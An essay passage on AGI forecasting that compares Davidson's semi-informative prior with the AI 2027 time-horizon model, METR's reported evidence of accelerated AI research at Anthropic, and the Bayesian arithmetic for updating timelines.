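For transistors, people measure the same quantity they want to forecast. AI has several good measures of how fast it is progressing but no agreed measure of how far it has left to go, so it meets only half of Davidson's condition.

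### A curve that ends in 45 months

When the distance to a target is unknown, a forecaster can assume one. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, came with a detailed model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of the model's two methods extends METR's trend from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, at an 80% success rate, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. One of the two main forecasters assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and the other assumed ten years.

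They gave about 40% weight to a curve with a constant doubling time and another 40% to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On the second curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The time for all of them together, however many there are, is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of where the curve starts or which threshold is chosen. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the threshold, leaving out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

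| Starting horizon | Bar | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 billionths of a second | 10 years of work | 234 months | just under 45 months |

The last row describes an AI system that can do essentially nothing, yet on the second curve it still becomes a superhuman coder in under four years. When a reader of the published code reset the starting horizon to 15 billionths of a second, the most likely date in the full simulation was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

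A forecaster who is certain of this curve in effect assigns zero probability to every date after the 45 months, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The curve is a prior, much more confident than any of Davidson's, although it looks like a conclusion from data. His rule also assumes a shape, but its long tail gives every date some probability.

The forecasters had three reasons to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. Going from tasks of a week to tasks of a year might need fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. METR had measured faster doublings in 2024 and 2025 than before. And an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. None of these reasons supports the figure of 10% in particular. The recent doublings could equally reflect a single jump to a faster but steady rate,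 and METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

The forecasters also cited the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. But if older models were released after longer delays, the release dates make progress look faster than it was. Eli Lifland, one of the two forecasters, agreed to drop that argument. A June 2025 revision of the forecasting model treated the 10% as uncertain, which the original had not, though Lifland still disagreed with critics about the general method.

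METR rejects a curve that eventually levels off because growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing, and because fitting such a curve to early data gives wildly different ceilings. These are sound reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but a trend that will level off in 2030 would look the same today as one that won't, so METR's preferred curve could miss a coming slowdown.

### Progress at twice the old rate

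Evidence from inside a leading company has since supported the general direction of the *AI 2027* model. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, where it had access to data on unreleased models and conducted about 15 staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

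METR estimated a twofold speed-up overall, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Staff who used the best internal model estimated in informal polls that they worked about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

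Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work.

The finding still surprised well-informed people. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their successors) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

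Davidson's priors would miss this speed-up almost entirely, because METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it, and a count of human researchers doesn't include AI systems. If a forecaster corrects for this by counting each year since October 2025 as two trials, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 rises from 2.4% to 18/389, or 4.6%. The doubled pace matters little to a forecaster who thinks the goal may be centuries away, but one who thought it was ten years away at the old rate would now expect to reach it in five.

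### Whether AGI has already arrived

These recalculations assume that nobody has built AGI. If someone has, the rule has nothing left to forecast, so the definition of AGI matters more than it did in 2020.

The Indian Express still called AGI "hypothetical" in November 2026 and described it as AI that outperforms humans on most tasks. Second Thoughts used the term for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Others have treated the goal as holding a convincingly human conversation, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Davidson sets a higher bar than any of these, requiring AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at no more than a human's cost.

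Under his definition, the evidence from Anthropic counts against AGI having arrived. Its staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still few. Research is a cognitive task, and so is the messy office work where AI systems fall short of their benchmark scores. Someone who prefers a "most tasks" definition could reasonably disagree, and might count 2025 or 2026 as a success instead of a failure.

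Davidson handles changing definitions by changing the inputs. A chess program of grandmaster strength, AGI and a superintelligent system would each get a different first-trial probability, because each is compared with different past projects. But his inputs are too rough to reflect a slight change in the definition. Although this mattered little when AI was far from meeting any definition of the goal, it matters more now because two forecasters with slightly different definitions could disagree about whether the goal has already been achieved.

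### Other forecasts, in 2021 and now

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, compared Davidson's forecast with Cotra's and with surveys of AI researchers. The forecasts concern slightly different milestones, and Cotra and Karnofsky both forecast "transformative" AI.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Cotra | 18% | over 50% | 80% |
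| Surveys of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Karnofsky's own view | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Davidson's figures are the lowest in every column. For 2036 they are within a factor of three of the others, but the gap grows much wider in later decades. His prior gives an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, mainly because it uses no evidence about how close anyone is to building it.

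By late 2026, people who follow the data closely were discussing much nearer dates. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI expects to build an AI researcher by March 2028. These aren't dates for AGI on Davidson's definition, because an AI that can do AI research might still fail at many other tasks. They are also an individual's projection and a company's stated goal, so they can't be compared directly with a survey of hundreds of researchers.

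### Moving from 4% to 50%

Bayes' rule determines how strong the specific evidence must be to justify a forecast far from the prior. A 4% prior probability of AGI by 2036 means odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Multiplying these odds by the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036 divided by its probability if it doesn't, gives the new odds. Raising the forecast from 4% to 50%, which is even odds, therefore requires evidence with a Bayes factor of 24.

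Suppose that AI systems as good as today's would exist by now in 60% of the cases where AGI arrives by 2036. The factor is 24 only if they would also exist in just 2.5% of the cases where it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that AI can't get this far and then stall for a decade will accept 2.5%. A forecaster who thinks AI might well master tasks that a computer can check, and then struggle for decades with the rest, might say 20%. The factor is then 3, and the estimate rises from 4% to only 11%. Much of the disagreement about AGI by 2036 is about this second percentage, which is why Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work matters so much.

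The calculation should also use an up-to-date prior, since the 4% was for the start of 2020. The prior is 2.4% at the end of 2026, so evidence must multiply the odds by 41 to raise it to 50%. Someone who thinks AGI is as likely as not by the end of 2029 needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 123, because the calendar-year rule gives 2027 through 2029 a probability of only 3/373, or 0.8%.

The table shows what different factors do to Davidson's low, central and high estimates and to the calendar-year figure.

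| Prior for AGI by 2036 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 24 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| 4% | 11% | 29% | 50% | 81% |
| 8% | 21% | 47% | 68% | 90% |
| 18% | 40% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

Davidson's low and high inputs give priors of 1% and 18%, which differ by a factor of about 22 in odds. The choice between them therefore matters almost as much as evidence that raises a probability from 4% to 50%. If the evidence multiplies the odds by only 3, the answer depends mostly on the prior. With a factor of 100, every row is at 50% or more, and most of the argument is about the evidence.

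Forecasters can easily overstate the factor by counting related evidence more than once. Three independent findings, each three times as likely if AGI is near, would give a factor of 27 and raise a 4% estimate to 53%. But METR's time horizons, Anthropic's benchmark index and the mathematical results of 2026 all reflect progress on tasks with checkable answers. If they amount to one finding, the factor is 3 and the estimate rises only to 11%. Evidence about messy work, where answers are harder to check, would add more than another benchmark because it could differ from these results.

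### How much weight the prior deserves

Some AI safety researchers have complained that Open Philanthropy and other funders relied far too heavily on Davidson's report. They believe funders' AGI timelines were two or three times as long as the typical safety researcher's, partly because of a method that had failed to predict AI that could pass for human in conversation.

Karnofsky's published figures don't fit this complaint well. For 2060 he gave 50%, close to Cotra's figure, while a plain average of Davidson, Cotra and the surveys is about 39%. For 2100 he gave 67%, while the average is 57%. At least in public, he gave Davidson's report less than equal weight, though these are only one person's estimates and don't show how he or others made grants.

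The claim that the method failed is also weaker than it sounds. If researchers reached human-like conversation in 2023, after 67 years, a prior that began at 1/300 gave that an 18% chance of happening by then, so the result is little evidence against the forecast. Because human-like conversation is easier than AGI, its starting probability should have been higher, which would make the result even less surprising. But the prior gave no warning as the milestone approached, which is a good reason to watch the technology as well.

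The safety researchers' dates may be biased too, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. People who side with the safety researchers suspect that funders, who tend to be generalists, are too slow to trust technical arguments. A forecaster can't tell from either suspicion which dates are right.

One way to weight the prior is to use it only for the case where the detailed model is wrong. Suppose a trend-based model gives AGI an 80% chance by 2036, and a forecaster gives the model a 20% chance of being sound. With the 2.4% prior for the other cases, the overall estimate is 18%, and 16 of those percentage points come from the model. Raising the prior to 10% increases the estimate only to 24%, while raising trust in the model to 50% increases it to 41%. Once a detailed model has a serious chance of being right, time is better spent testing it than refining the first-trial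 probability.

The prior is still useful for deciding which models to test hardest. Under the faster curve in *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder was certain within about four years of the start of 2025. Davidson's calendar-year rule gives AGI about a 1% chance over those four years. A superhuman coder is an easier goal than AGI, so the two probabilities needn't agree, but a forecaster should look for evidence that explains such a large gap. In this case, most of the gap came from the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
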